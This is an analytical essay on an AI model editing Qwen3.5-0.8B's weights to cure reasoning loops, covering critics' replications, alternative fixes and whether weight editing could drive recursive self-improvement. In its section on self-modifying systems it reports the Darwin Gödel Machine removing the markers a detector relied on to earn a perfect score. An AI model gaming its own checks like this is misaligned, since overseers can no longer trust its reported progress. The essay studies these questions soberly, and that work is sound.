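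The Qwen edit itself gives little support to López's fear that frontier models will become harder to evaluate and control, because anyone can inspect every number it changed. Companies could secretly edit their own closed models, but they can already retrain them without telling anyone. Weight editing would make control harder if it let models change faster than people can test them, but the experiment provides no evidence on whether it does.

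### Does the label fit?

凤凰网科技 writes that the MIT researchers explicitly connected their work to recursive self-improvement. This may partly refer to the earlier work's suggestion, mentioned by Fan and colleagues, that future research could have a model edit its own weights. But the label has to fit what Astra did to Qwen, since plans for a later experiment don't change what this one did.

The experiment clearly counts as recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense, where one AI modifies another. But this sense is too broad to make the result a turning point. AI had been helping to build other AI systems for some time, as Amodei writes in his essay, and only the method was unexpected.

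The experiment partly fits what Amodei meant by recursive self-improvement, which is the automation of AI research. Astra diagnosed and repaired a fault without being told how. Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher would have gone about it the same way. That counts against the claim that the feat was superhuman, but it supports the view that Astra did a researcher's job. However, nobody has measured whether Astra did the job faster or more cheaply than a person would have, and the edited Qwen has no role in building the next generation of models. The experiment shows a skill that a lab could use to automate its research, but it is not an example of a lab doing so.

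By López's own definition, the experiment was not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Astra worked alone during the session, but people chose the task, the tools, the budget and the tests. Astra produced a lightly edited copy of an existing model rather than a new one, and no one would call that copy more advanced than Astra.

Fan and colleagues believe that a model rewriting its own weights is "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", but "necessary" is too strong. An AI could design and train its successor in the usual way without editing any weights directly, which is the route Anthropic describes. Weight editing would matter to that route if edits could someday do what training cannot. For now, it is more relevant that Astra carried out a small research project with little help, and this would be just as relevant if it had fixed Qwen by fine-tuning.

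## Was this a new ability, and does it beat ordinary methods?

According to Takehi and colleagues, language models read and write weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Critics disputed the comparison with humans within a day, mostly by argument. Testing the comparison with algorithms took longer because it required running other methods on the same model.

### Could a human researcher have done it?

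Goedecke replied on 3 November with a method for fixing a looping model by hand. It involves comparing the model's residual streams on looping and non-looping texts, then trimming the weights that contribute most to the difference, which is almost exactly what Astra did. Goedecke calls it basically the method of Heretic, an open-source tool that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests by deleting a single pattern from its weights.

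The individual techniques in the recipe are even older. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a study of weight-space programming on a small vision-language model, traces rank-one changes to MLP output matrices to 2022, steering along a difference of averages to 2023, and removing a direction from a model to 2024. A researcher who knew this literature already had all the techniques needed for the Qwen edit.

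However, Goedecke wrote the recipe after reading about Astra's, and a method looks more obvious once someone has shown that it works. A fair test would give human researchers the same model, prompt and budget, but none of the critics ran one. Heretic is better evidence than the recipe because it shows that people had already automated a very similar edit for another behaviour. Goedecke is wrong that Qwen started looping after 32,000 tokens, though this doesn't affect the argument. The test cut answers off at about that point, so the loops that ruined the score must have begun earlier.

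Goedecke is no more surprised by the toy networks Astra wrote from scratch, since people have also written small neural networks by hand. Astra also identified games from raw weights without running code, and Goedecke does regard the mental arithmetic this took as superhuman. When a commenter complained that this assessment was too grudging, Goedecke replied that the results were very impressive, but not much more surprising than what the same models could already do in mathematics.

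Goedecke also predicts that AI will help AI research by improving training rather than by changing weights directly. This prediction depends on how well weight edits work compared with training, which others measured later in the month. It doesn't follow from the point about human researchers.

### What Astra did with and without code

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects to the way the MIT post combines its experiments. Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, compares it to a magic act in which the magician performs one trick by several methods. The audience assumes there is only one method, so each performance seems to rule out the correct explanation of the last. Honnibal went through the experiments and recorded what Astra could use in each. An abridged version looks like this:

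| What Astra did | Weights in the network | Could it run Python? | Could it run the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the game or shape a network was trained on | 17,000–24,000 | No | No |
| Repaired a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | No | No, but it saw one recorded failure |
| Wrote small game-playing networks | 20,000 | No | No |
| Identified the language of a small transformer | 7.2 million | Yes | No |
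| Wrote a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Yes | Yes, in some runs |
| Repaired Qwen | 800 million | Yes | Yes, 50 passes |

Astra wrote programs to analyse Qwen, as human engineers do all the time. A reader of the MIT post's summary could easily conclude that it spotted the fault by looking through the weights, because the summary begins with what Astra can tell "just by looking at the raw weights" and moves on to Qwen with the word "likewise". Willison also thinks that what a model can do with raw weights alone should be considered separately from what it can do with code.

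Honnibal thinks Astra's success at one task is little evidence of the ability needed for another, because it used different techniques. A single technique that could both write a small game network and improve a large language model would require some overall grasp of what weights do.

The car network is a partial exception, because Astra repaired it from the plain numbers without running any code. So Astra can understand and repair a trained network unaided, but Qwen is more than 4,000 times the size of that one. The MIT team's definition of weight-space programming also doesn't exclude code. It requires only that the model reason about what the weights compute and not use a training loop, and the Qwen edit meets both conditions. The word "natively" is misleading, though, because it suggests that Astra needed no tools.

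### A weight edit that is also activation steering

Wang and colleagues, a team at the University of California, San Diego, think Astra acted like a clever researcher who applied an existing technique. Activation steering normally leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, a separate piece of code adds a vector to the residual stream:

x ← x + c·u

Here u is the direction of the push and c is its strength, which in the simplest version is the same at every token. In April 2026, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* that c should vary with the context while u stays fixed, and found that this consistently beat steering with a fixed strength. Brandon Hsu and Mikhail Belkin, who both worked on that paper, are also two of the critique's four authors, so they were comparing Astra's edit with their own method.

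Because the edit is rank-one, it adds (v · h)u to the stream at a token with activations h, where v lists the change to each column. This pushes the stream along u with strength c = v · h. Adding the same vector at the same place, without changing Qwen's weights, would give the same model apart from rounding. Wang and colleagues therefore call the edit a special case of context-dependent steering, in which the strength is a linear function of the activations.

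Astra set v by a fixed formula, but other values might work better. The San Diego team kept the direction u and trained a "sensing vector" to determine how strongly to push at each token, which made the edit more effective.

Astra's invented texts also gave a better loop direction than Qwen's real answers, probably because looping passages in real answers come later than productive ones and may deal with a different part of the problem. The difference between the averages then reflects those differences as well as looping.

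The equivalence is limited evidence about originality, because it holds for any rank-one change to an MLP block's final matrix, including one that comes from gradient training. Astra's link to earlier work is the way it found u, by averaging activations over contrasting texts and subtracting one average from the other. Editing and steering also differ in practice, because an edited model works in any software that runs Qwen, while steering needs extra code each time.

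### Turning thinking mode off

A simpler way to stop the loops was to leave thinking mode off, which is the default for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The loops are mainly a problem when a user turns it on. On 3 November, a user called carlostoledo1891 posted a public comment, called an issue, in the GitHub repository where the MIT team had put its logs. Novaknown reports that the user first repeated the MIT test on unedited Qwen and got 7.2% on MATH-500, close to the published 7.9%. The user then switched thinking off, chose the settings that the model card recommends for that mode, and kept the limit of 32,768 tokens. Unedited Qwen now scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts the answers. The number of answers that ran out of tokens fell from about 1,860 of 2,000 to 6.

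This is the source of the claim that Qwen scores 44 to 52% without any edit. Other people's runs support it fairly well. Jonathan Coletti, who replicated the edit independently, got 45.8% from unedited Qwen with thinking off, and Syed got 41.0% when the model always picked its most probable next token. The score falls when answers have to be short. The GitHub user got only 30.0% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and agreed that the number "depends on the token limit as much as on the model".

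In the default mode, the edit may even do slight harm. Coletti found that with thinking off, the edited model scored 2.2 points lower than the original on MATH-500 (95% confidence interval −4.3 to −0.1) and a point or two lower on GSM8K and IFEval. Syed also measured a drop on MATH-500, from 41.0% to 37.2%, but found small gains on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a coding test. The harm on competition maths looks real but small, and the other differences could be noise.

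The MIT researchers answer that they tested "a reasonable setting where the model loops" and that switching thinking off does not repair the weights. That is true, but someone who wants to use Qwen for maths also needs to know how repaired thinking compares with no thinking. In Coletti's runs, repaired thinking scored 50.2% and no thinking scored 45.8%. By this comparison, Astra's edit adds about 4 points rather than 40, and the edited model uses many more tokens to get them. The sixfold gain measures how completely the edit repaired one mode of the model, but the improvement in maths was much smaller for a user who was free to choose the settings.

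### Replacing the search with a linear program

Barry noticed that the slowest part of Astra's work, the 8-hour search for columns and a strength, was in effect a linear program, which standard software can solve. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of unknowns while keeping other weighted sums of them within set limits. Here the unknowns are the entries of v, and the push v · h is a weighted sum of those entries.

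To set up the constraints, Barry labelled some tokens in unedited Qwen's own answers as looping, because they lay deep inside a loop, and others as productive, because they came well before any loop. The program then looks for the smallest v, measured by the sum of its entries' absolute values, that pushes the stream away from the loop direction by at least a set amount at every looping token and moves it along that direction by no more than a small tolerance at every productive token.

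Suppose a layer had only two columns, with activations (1, 2) at a looping token and (1, 0) at a productive one. If the push must be −1 or lower at the looping token and no larger than 0.1 in size at the productive one, the smallest solution is v = (0, −0.5). This gives a push of −1 at the looping token and zero at the productive one. It leaves the first column unchanged because that column is equally active at both tokens. With real data, no v satisfies every constraint, so the program allows violations but penalises them. Minimising the sum of the entries' absolute values still tends to set most entries to exactly zero, so the solution determines which columns to change as well as how much to change them.

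Barry kept the 8 columns with the largest effect in each layer and solved again for those. Eight columns of 1,024 weights in two layers make 16,384 weights, nearly all of which changed. Each solution took about a minute with a solver that Barry wrote for a GPU, the kind of chip used for AI, and over 20 minutes with an off-the-shelf one. The scores below come from problems that Barry did not use for fitting or tuning:

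| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own answers | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

With Astra's loop direction, the linear program does as well as Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights. For the last row, Barry found the direction without a language model, by sorting the tokens with a simple repetition detector and subtracting the averages. With this direction, the program does about 4 points worse on both maths tests than with Astra's, which fits the San Diego team's finding that Astra's invented texts were the better source. The gap is modest, perhaps because the program adjusts the strengths to suit whichever direction it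 is given.

Barry had a head start, because both versions edit layers 15 and 19, which Astra had picked out. Astra also worked under tighter rules. The prompt in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, which repeats the experiment with Claude, forbids gradients, optimisers, and any fitting or regressing. If the MIT prompt had the same wording, Astra was not allowed to do what Barry did, and the rules partly explain its 8 hours of trial and error.

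Finding a small edit doesn't require a solver either. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B and a larger model with 9 billion weights. Syed notes that one edit in that study changed only 1,023 weights and raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45 points.

### Gradient training on the same fault

The MIT team did not compare Astra's edit with ordinary training on an equally small set of weights, but Syed did. Syed had Qwen answer 7,498 training problems four times each with thinking off, and kept up to two correct answers per problem, 7,111 in all. Syed rewrote these in the format of thinking mode, so that each showed a finished chain of reasoning leading to an answer, and then trained only the weights with the largest gradients on these examples.

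With a limit of 4,096 tokens, unedited Qwen scored 15.4% on MATH-500. Training 140 weights raised the score to 39.0%, 1,398 weights to 42.9%, and 139,750 weights to 45.5%. The training took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU. Generating the training examples took nearly an hour more, but 50 of them were enough for most of the gain.

As a control, Syed trained weights in random positions. Training 1,398 of them barely changed accuracy, which rose to 16.3%. Training 139,750, roughly the number Astra changed, raised it to 43.4%, almost as high as training the carefully chosen weights. The MIT post's summary stresses that Astra changed only 0.016% of the weights, but this result makes that small share poor evidence that Astra chose them precisely.

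The gradient edits also work differently from Astra's. In the edit of 1,398 weights, 64% of the changes fall in four columns in the first three layers. The activations that feed these columns hardly vary from token to token, so changing a column adds nearly the same vector at every token. Syed confirmed this on a version trained only in those four columns. On 96 problems, adding three fixed vectors to unedited Qwen worked about as well as that version. The core of the gradient edit is therefore steering with a constant strength, whereas Astra's edit pushes 40 to 56% harder inside loops than in reasoning that finishes.

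Syed then repeated the MIT test with its limit of 32,768 tokens. "Accuracy" again includes correct answers after which the model ran out of tokens, while "finished and correct" excludes them.

| Version of Qwen | Accuracy | Finished and correct | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 55.7% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Gradient edit, 1,398 weights | 47.1% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Gradient edit, 139,750 weights | 46.1% | 45.6% | 7,501 |
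| Same gradient edit at half strength | 50.8% | 46.7% | 16,230 |
| Astra's edit plus gradient edit | 49.7% | 49.7% | 4,382 |
| Astra's edit plus gradient edit at half strength | 62.9% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit beats each gradient edit here under both rules, but it does much worse than they do at lower limits. At about 4,000 tokens, 39.5% of the answers from the model with 1,398 trained weights were finished and correct, compared with 6.7% with Astra's edit. The gradient edits stay ahead at every limit up to about 16,000 tokens, and Astra's edit overtakes them somewhere between 16,000 and 32,768.

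Astra's edit fails mostly by leaving the reasoning unfinished, while the smaller gradient edit fails mostly by finishing with a wrong answer. With Astra's edit, 67.8% of the answers close their reasoning and 76.8% of those are right, for an overall score of 52.1%. With the gradient edit, 87.6% close but only 52.2% of those are right, for an overall score of 45.7%. The training data probably explains the difference. Syed trained on short answers, with at most 1,536 tokens of reasoning that Qwen had written with thinking off, and half of the trained model's answers came in under 1,200 tokens. In effect, Syed taught thinking mode to behave like the mode without thinking, and it scored about as well as that mode does. Training on long chains that end properly might do better, but Syed did not try it. Astra's lead at 32,768 tokens is therefore over one training recipe and doesn't show that its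 edit beats gradient training in general.

Adding the two edits at full strength made Qwen stop too soon, with a median answer of about 1,000 tokens. With the gradient edit at half strength, Qwen kept most of the long reasoning and finished 91.8% of its answers, and the share that were finished and correct rose to 62.2%. Syed chose the best of three strengths using the same MATH-500 test, so 62.2% is probably a little high, but quarter strength also beat Astra's edit by 7.7 points. The combined model clearly beats every result anyone got from unedited Qwen with thinking off, so it is the best evidence that thinking mode was worth repairing.

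Astra's edit may also carry over to other kinds of problem better than gradient edits do. On HumanEval, a coding test, unedited Qwen finished its reasoning within 4,096 tokens on 61 of 164 problems. Astra's edit raised this to 105, while the largest gradient edit, trained on maths alone, lowered it to 36. Astra's edit scored 32.3%, unedited Qwen 27.4% and the gradient edit 23.8%, but gaps of this size could be chance on such a small test.

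### Tasks other than stopping loops

Looping is unusually easy to fix by editing weights, because a push along one direction removes much of it. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested frontier models as weight editors on tasks defined by sixteen examples. The edits they completed matched fine-tuning. On a model with 7 billion weights, six completed edits averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.

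The AI editors won that comparison with help from what they already knew about the task, while fine-tuning had only the examples. When the editors also had to rely on the examples alone, only the strongest of them stayed close to fine-tuning. The study concludes that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy". Legibility here means that a researcher can look at the weights and find what the edit does.

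*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports five further gradient-free edits meant to improve the spatial reasoning of the Qwen model Astra had already repaired, in which the loops were mostly gone. None of them worked. In one attempt, Astra changed 85,519 values, and the model's correct answers fell from 34 to 31 out of 128 on one test and from 69 to 65 out of 200 on another, which was no better than the result of a random change of the same size. Training could still improve the same repaired model, since Syed's gradient edit added 10 points, though on maths rather than spatial reasoning.

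### What was new

These comparisons give little support to the claim that Astra repairs a language model better than conventional algorithms do, and they mostly support Goedecke's prediction about training. The method was not new either, though AI models had only recently become able to use it. Honnibal grants that models of a year or two earlier would have failed at all of the MIT tasks, and that working out how to edit a network productively is "not nothing". Astra chose the procedure and carried it out, whereas Barry, Syed and the San Diego team all had Astra's answer before they started.

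The ban on training made this a test of weight editing, but a laboratory that wanted a better model would have no reason to impose it. Without the ban, an AI researcher could try steering, a linear program and fine-tuning, then combine whatever worked. Syed's study produced the best score of all and cost about $49 in computing, and Claude helped write the code for its experiments.

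## Could an AI keep improving itself by editing weights?

Astra's repair of Qwen was a one-off, and so were the rival repairs by linear program and gradient training. Weight editing would become recursive self-improvement in the strict sense only if each edit led to a better next edit, many times over. A loop like that needs at least five things:

- The AI has access to its own weights.
- Its edits make it better at editing, as well as at whatever they were meant to improve.
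- The methods work on a network as large as the AI itself.
- The AI can tell reliably whether an edit has helped.
- The gains do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next.

Access is the easiest to arrange, because it only takes permission. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights in a Python session, and OpenAI could do the same for Astra on its own computers. Qwen edited a copy of its weights while running on the originals, so a bad edit could not disable it partway through.

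### Edits that improve the editor

Nobody has tested directly whether a self-edited model is a better editor. Fan and colleagues list that test, in which the edited model runs the next session, as future work. Their eight sessions all started from the same weights and differed only in their random seed, so no session built on an earlier edit. They write that the model's accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, and the three edits that the model submitted did score 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order. But because the sessions were independent, the order is not evidence of self-improvement, and three different scores come out in ascending order one time in six by chance.

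Indirect evidence suggests that editing skill grows with general ability. Fan and colleagues gave the same task and tools to four sizes of Qwen3.5. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and most of its code failed to run. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to parts of themselves. The 9-billion model then tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal any harm, and it submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Only the 27-billion model measured its own activations before editing and dropped the edits that failed its tests. Fan and colleagues conclude that scale adds "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". This evidence is thin because the smaller models had only one session each on their own weights, but larger models also scored higher in a broader comparison. *WeightBench* (Marasini,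 Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language models 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing other networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.40, the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.47 and the larger Opus 5.5 averaged 0.54.

If editing skill is mostly skill at planning and running experiments, edits would have to improve those abilities for self-improvement to continue. An edit that stops the model from getting stuck in loops might help a little, since the model could then get more done in a session, but it can only gain that advantage once.

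### From small networks to a frontier model

The agents in *WeightBench* did best on small networks. When writing a network from scratch, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.86. On repairs they averaged 0.40 and 0.57, although GPT-6.1 Sol skipped the four tasks about reasoning loops. No agent's repair of a language model came close to a fix fitted with gradients. These scores are lower bounds, because any run flagged by an automatic audit counts as zero until a person reviews it. Neither Astra nor Claude Fable was tested.

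One difficulty is that weights have no fixed layout. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network does, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Three neurons can be ordered in 6 ways, while the 3,584 in each of Qwen3.5-0.8B's MLP blocks can be ordered in 3,584! ways, a number with more than 11,000 digits. A list of changed positions and values is therefore useless for any other model, and only the procedure that produced it can be reused.

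The procedure has also worked on a model more than thirty times as large, though with smaller gains. In one early session, Qwen3.5-27B compared its activations on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens, much as Astra had compared looping with productive text. It then removed 5% of the difference from two matrices in layer 8, which raised its accuracy by 1.1 points. Its best edit, which added 6.6 points, instead raised a single setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers that use linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute and has a fading memory. According to the model's own explanation, this makes the memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less.

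Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could find a fault in a network of its own size. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero, and told the model only that some values were corrupted. The model found the matrix, in which one weight was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 healthy matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0%. The model did diagnose a fault in a large network, but that fault stood out far more than an ordinary weakness such as poor geometry, which would not be expected to show up as one enormous weight.

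Developers could also make networks easier to edit. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) trains a vision model while rehearsing the edits that AI agents will later make to it. If this works for larger models, developers could prepare each generation for the next edit, but the self-improvement loop would then include gradient training again.

### Writing, testing and revising

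Some of the MIT experiments come closer to a loop than the Qwen edit does. The car controller repair is the furthest from one, because Astra made a single edit and never saw the result.

Astra also wrote networks for three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, again in one reply and without a trial run. Maier compares their average scores over 1,000 episodes with those of networks that the MIT team trained by trial and error, using a standard method called PPO:

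| Game | Astra's network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Handwritten weights can evidently beat trained ones by a wide margin. In Breakout, Astra worked out that the network should calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there, then translated that rule into weights. Maier points out that the report lacks the obvious comparison with the same rule written as ordinary code. This approach is limited as a route to self-improvement because somebody has to know the rule first, and no one can write down the rules that would reproduce GPT-6 Astra's abilities.

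The Go network is the closest of these to a loop. Astra wrote 1,480,274 weights for a network that plays on a small 9×9 board. Written without any forward passes, the network won 54 to 55% of 2,000 games against each of two small trained networks. With a budget of 50 passes, Astra could play practice games against fixed opponents and revise the network, and it kept a change only if the network won more, according to *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights in a Multi-UAV Aerial Base Station* (2026). That network won 81 to 84%. Against a trained network of its own size that had learned from 20.5 million games, it won 70 to 79%, while the version written without passes won 26 to 43%. Astra produced only one network per budget, but these gaps are too large to be explained by luck in the games themselves. Repeated testing and editing can therefore produce cumulative gains within a project,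 but here only the Go network improved, not Astra.

*Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes a stricter version of this cycle, tried with Claude Fable 5.2. Claude had to set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST image set. It could not use fitting, regression or search. After each of 50 attempts, Claude saw only the loss, the accuracy and a table of which digits the network had confused on 10,000 training images.

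In the best of three runs, Claude began with line detectors and digit templates drawn from formulas, and the classifier got 29% of the test digits wrong. The error fell to 17% by step 18 and to 11% by step 31, when Claude rebuilt the classifier from measurements it had made along the way. By step 50 it was 8.7%. The first 17 revisions removed about two-fifths of the errors, while the last 19 removed about a fifth of those that remained. All three runs were still improving when they ended, at 88.3 to 91.3% accuracy, which is roughly what ordinary training with the optimiser Adam reaches after 50 steps. Matching those 50 steps is impressive, but it is a poor way to build a better model because ordinary training can run for thousands of steps with very little compute.

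### Telling a gain from noise

Practice games show fairly clearly whether a Go program has improved. Language models are harder to test, and the self-editing experiment shows how easily a self-improvement loop could go wrong. Before Qwen3.5-27B submitted an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit on 256 reserved practice problems, with two answers per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The final evaluation used 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens.

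| Edit | Change in the quick check | Change in the final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | +2.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Session 2 | +6.6 points | +4.0 points |
| Session 8 | +2.5 points | +6.6 points |

The edits from sessions 1 and 8 looked identical in the quick check, but one turned out to have no detectable effect and the other was the best of all. The standard error of 1.2 points explains some of this difference. The quick check's shorter limit on answer length probably explains more, because an edit that helps the model finish long answers helps less when every answer has to be short.

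Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many answers, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of answers. If the gain halved in every round, a check that needed 512 answers at first would need more than 500,000 after five halvings. Long tests already held GPT-6 Astra back. In its first session, with the limit at 16,384 tokens, time ran out after 7 of its 20 forward passes, and it withdrew its edit. With the limit at 4,096, it used all 20 and measured a gain of 1.1 points from the edit.

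An editor could run fewer tests if it knew beforehand which edits were impossible. In five *WeightBench* tasks, AI models had to judge whether another model has a hidden skill that an edit could release or lacks the skill altogether. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. Marasini and colleagues allowed them to inspect only the weights, so for now an editor has to try an edit and test it to find out.

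### What is left after one fix

Even a perfectly measured fix runs out. After Astra's edit, 66.9% of Qwen3.5-0.8B's answers to MATH-500 finished, and the score was 48.1%. Suppose a second edit made every answer finish, and the newly finished ones were right as often as the others:

48.1 / 66.9 ≈ 0.72

The score would stop rising near 72%. The second edit would add at most 24 points, compared with 40 for the first, and a third edit for the same fault would add nothing.

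This estimate is rough and probably too high. Some cut-off answers earn credit (the original model scored 7.9% with only 7.0% finished), so the finished ones were probably right less than 72% of the time. The problems where Qwen still loops may also be harder. When Syed's combined edit let more answers finish, 68% of the finished ones were right, compared with 77% for Astra's edit alone, though the shorter reasoning may have contributed.

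The results for Qwen3.5-27B give a cleaner picture, because Fan and colleagues gave no credit for answers that ran out of tokens:

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Finished | Correct | Correct as a share of finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| Edit from session 2 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Edit from session 8 | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

The last column shows that finished answers were no more likely to be right than before, so all of the gain came from finishing more often. The model's score on these problems would level off at around 86%, however many edits of this kind it made.

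As in the arithmetic behind "foom", let r be the ratio of each round's gain to the last. If r is below 1 and the first round gains g, the total T satisfies T = g + rT, because everything after the first round is a copy of the whole series scaled down by r. So

T = g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

which is finite however many rounds there are. Astra's edit reduced the share of cut-off answers from 93.0% to 33.1%, leaving about 36% of them. If every further edit also left 36% of what remained, and the score rose in proportion, r would be 0.36 and the gains would be 40.2 points, 14.5, 5.2 and so on. They add up to about 63 points, and the score would level off near 71%.

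A loop therefore needs new faults to repair or, better, edits that add abilities. The evidence for either is poor, because attempts to improve Gemma's maths and the repaired Qwen's spatial reasoning failed.

### When do the returns hold up?

Weight edits are only one way to improve AI software, and the returns to research as a whole could stay steady even if the returns to edits dwindle. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

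The answer depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Eth and Davidson call this number r, but it differs from the r above, so call it λ here. If S is software efficiency and I is total effort so far, then S = I^λ. Each doubling of S requires I to grow by a factor of 2^(1/λ), so each doubling takes 2^(1/λ) times as much new effort as the last. Meanwhile the AI researchers run on the improved software and work twice as fast. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

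2^(1/λ) / 2

Each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before if λ is 0.8 (a factor of 1.19), and 11% less time if λ is 1.2 (a factor of 0.89). Whenever λ is below 1, progress slows down but never reaches a ceiling, which is a milder outcome than the finite total for a single fault. Above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. With λ = 1.2 and six months for the first doubling, infinitely many doublings would fit into 6 / (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months. That is impossible, so λ would have to fall at some point as software approached its physical limits.

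Eth and Davidson compared past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms with the growth in research effort, and concluded that λ could well be above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden's follow-up the same year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central estimate of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The question remains open because that range includes values well below and well above the threshold of 1.

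The main objection is that compute would limit progress, because AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. In the past the supply of both researchers and chips grew, so the historical record does not show what happens when only the number of researchers grows. If extra researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. Davidson replies that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need and that abler researchers learn more from each experiment. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading laboratories to estimate whether research labour can replace compute. It could in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

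This objection also applies to weight editing. Writing an edit takes almost no compute, but testing whether it worked takes more, as the slow tests of Qwen3.5-27B showed. Nobody can estimate λ for weight editing until someone runs several rounds of it in a row.

### Systems built to modify themselves

Other researchers have built systems that include more of the self-improvement loop. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL, 2025), a model wrote study notes on a passage and trained on them, and reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers. After two rounds of this, the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passages without seeing them again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. SEAL therefore made the model better at modifying itself, which the weight-editing experiments did not try to do. But as the model trained on one passage after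 another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

Forgetting is a serious obstacle for any long chain of changes. Kim's table-based language model avoids it. After Kim added 10,000 facts in sequence, the model answered 99.9% of the questions about them correctly and kept 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning methods recalled at most 36.3% of the facts and badly damaged the model. This is the best evidence that thousands of changes can accumulate safely, but it doesn't come from editing weights. Kim's method stores each new fact as a separate record outside the network, because writing the facts into the tables had failed.

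The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, meaning the tools and instructions its language model uses. It tests each new version on coding problems and keeps an archive of versions that later ones can build on. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. A control in which the agent making the changes never improved did worse, which suggests that better agents made better changes. However, the language model's weights never changed, which limits how far such a process can go.

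The Darwin Gödel Machine also shows how a self-improvement loop can corrupt the measure of its own progress. When the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code relied on.

| System | What changes | Does the changed system make the next change? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's Go network | Another network's weights, by direct editing | No |
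| Qwen3.5-27B (Fan and colleagues) | Its own weights, by direct editing | No |
| SEAL | Its own weights, by training on its own notes | Yes, between rounds of reinforcement learning |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own program, but not its weights | Yes |

Nobody has yet shown a model improving itself by directly editing its own weights. Testing this would take little compute, since the sessions behind Qwen3.5-27B's largest gains took a few hours each on a single GPU. Ten rounds, each run by the model that the previous round produced, would take days, and the sizes of the ten gains would give a first estimate of r.

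## How far does AI already automate AI research?

If AI takes over enough of the work that a lab's researchers do now, the lab will produce its next model sooner, even if people stay in charge throughout. OpenAI is working towards this, and stated in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) that its first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, use it to work on alignment, and find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

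Astra's session with Qwen was a small research project, with the same stages as a larger one:

| Stage | What Astra did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Nothing | Picked the model and the subject, and mentioned looping in the prompt |
| Diagnosing the fault | Confirmed the loops and traced them to two layers | Supplied a Python sandbox and practice problems |
| Designing a method | Wrote the contrasting texts and chose the formula for the edit | Ruled out training |
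| Running it | Wrote and ran the code | Set the budget |
| Judging the result | Compared edits on practice problems and picked one | Ran the final tests, and later compared the edit with other methods |

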